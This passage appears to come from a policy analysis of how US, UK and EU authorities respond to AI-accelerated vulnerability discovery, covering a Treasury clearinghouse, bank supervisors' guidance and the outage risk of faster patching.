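In June, President Trump ordered the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, working with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who scans which software, check the flaws found, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

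curl is a good example of why this is needed. It was one of the first projects in OpenAI's scheme and also receives reports from Anthropic, so two companies are searching the same code and a small team has to answer both. A shared list could spare maintainers much of that work. The Treasury's lead should suit banks, but the clause names neither the health department nor the energy department.

The order's trusted partners, which the government helps choose, could also include suppliers to small operators. A company whose software runs in hundreds of small hospitals would be a good choice, because one fix to that software would reach all of them.

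The order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would make security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. It provides no new money. It tells the budget office to look for existing grants, but these would go to people developing AI tools for finding flaws, not to hospitals that need to fix the flaws.

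The deadlines for the clearinghouse and CISA's guidance passed on July 2. Two days earlier, Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse and to share information about new ways around its safeguards. The White House order doesn't require anyone to publish how many flaws the clearinghouse has checked or how many patches have reached small operators. Without such figures, outsiders can't judge whether the clearinghouse is helping rural hospitals.

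### What supervisors told firms to do

In May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury told British financial firms to prepare for attacks that use frontier AI. Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI* summarises their joint statement. The authorities said that boards should understand the risk, and that firms should fix flaws faster, track weaknesses in suppliers' and open-source software, and plan how to recover. They also encouraged firms to use automated and AI-based defences.

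These steps fall within existing resilience rules, as Bailey told Parliament in July, so firms mostly have to do familiar things faster. He said the Bank was considering whether to expect more of the most important services. One option is to make sure a firm can rebuild its systems from nothing in an isolated environment. Another is a "stand-in facility" that provides a minimum service while the main system is down. Both would help regardless of which model an attacker used, and also in outages that no attacker caused.

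The European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises directly. According to Regulation Tomorrow, each bank had until October 31 to submit an action plan with specific measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. The ECB will compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. It also postponed its annual IT questionnaire from September to February, presumably to give security staff more time for security work.

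Smaller EU banks did not get the letter, because national authorities supervise them. In July the EU's financial supervisors were still working with those authorities on what to expect of firms.

In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a warning to every sector. Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* quotes the alliance as saying that cyber risk is a "leadership responsibility" and that controls must work during a real incident. The advice is sound, but a community hospital's board can't act on much of it without money.

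### When the fix causes the outage

Almost all of this advice leads to more patching, and every patch has some chance of breaking the system it protects. Suppose one patch in a thousand causes a serious outage. A bank that installs 100 patches a year has a roughly 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of at least one such outage. If AI tools raise the number to 1,000, the chance is about 63%, even if the bank tests each patch as carefully as before. With the same staff and ten times as many patches, the bank would probably test each one less carefully, which would raise the chance further.

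Waiting is also risky. The ESRB points out that attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs, so once a fix is released, defenders need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

A faulty update endangers a whole sector more when everyone installs it at once, as happened with CrowdStrike in 2024. Installing an update on a few machines first limits the damage but leaves the others exposed for longer. Banks can also reserve their fastest patching for flaws that an attacker could reach. Fixes for weaknesses that other controls already cover, like some of those in the British government's trial on its own code, can wait for proper testing.
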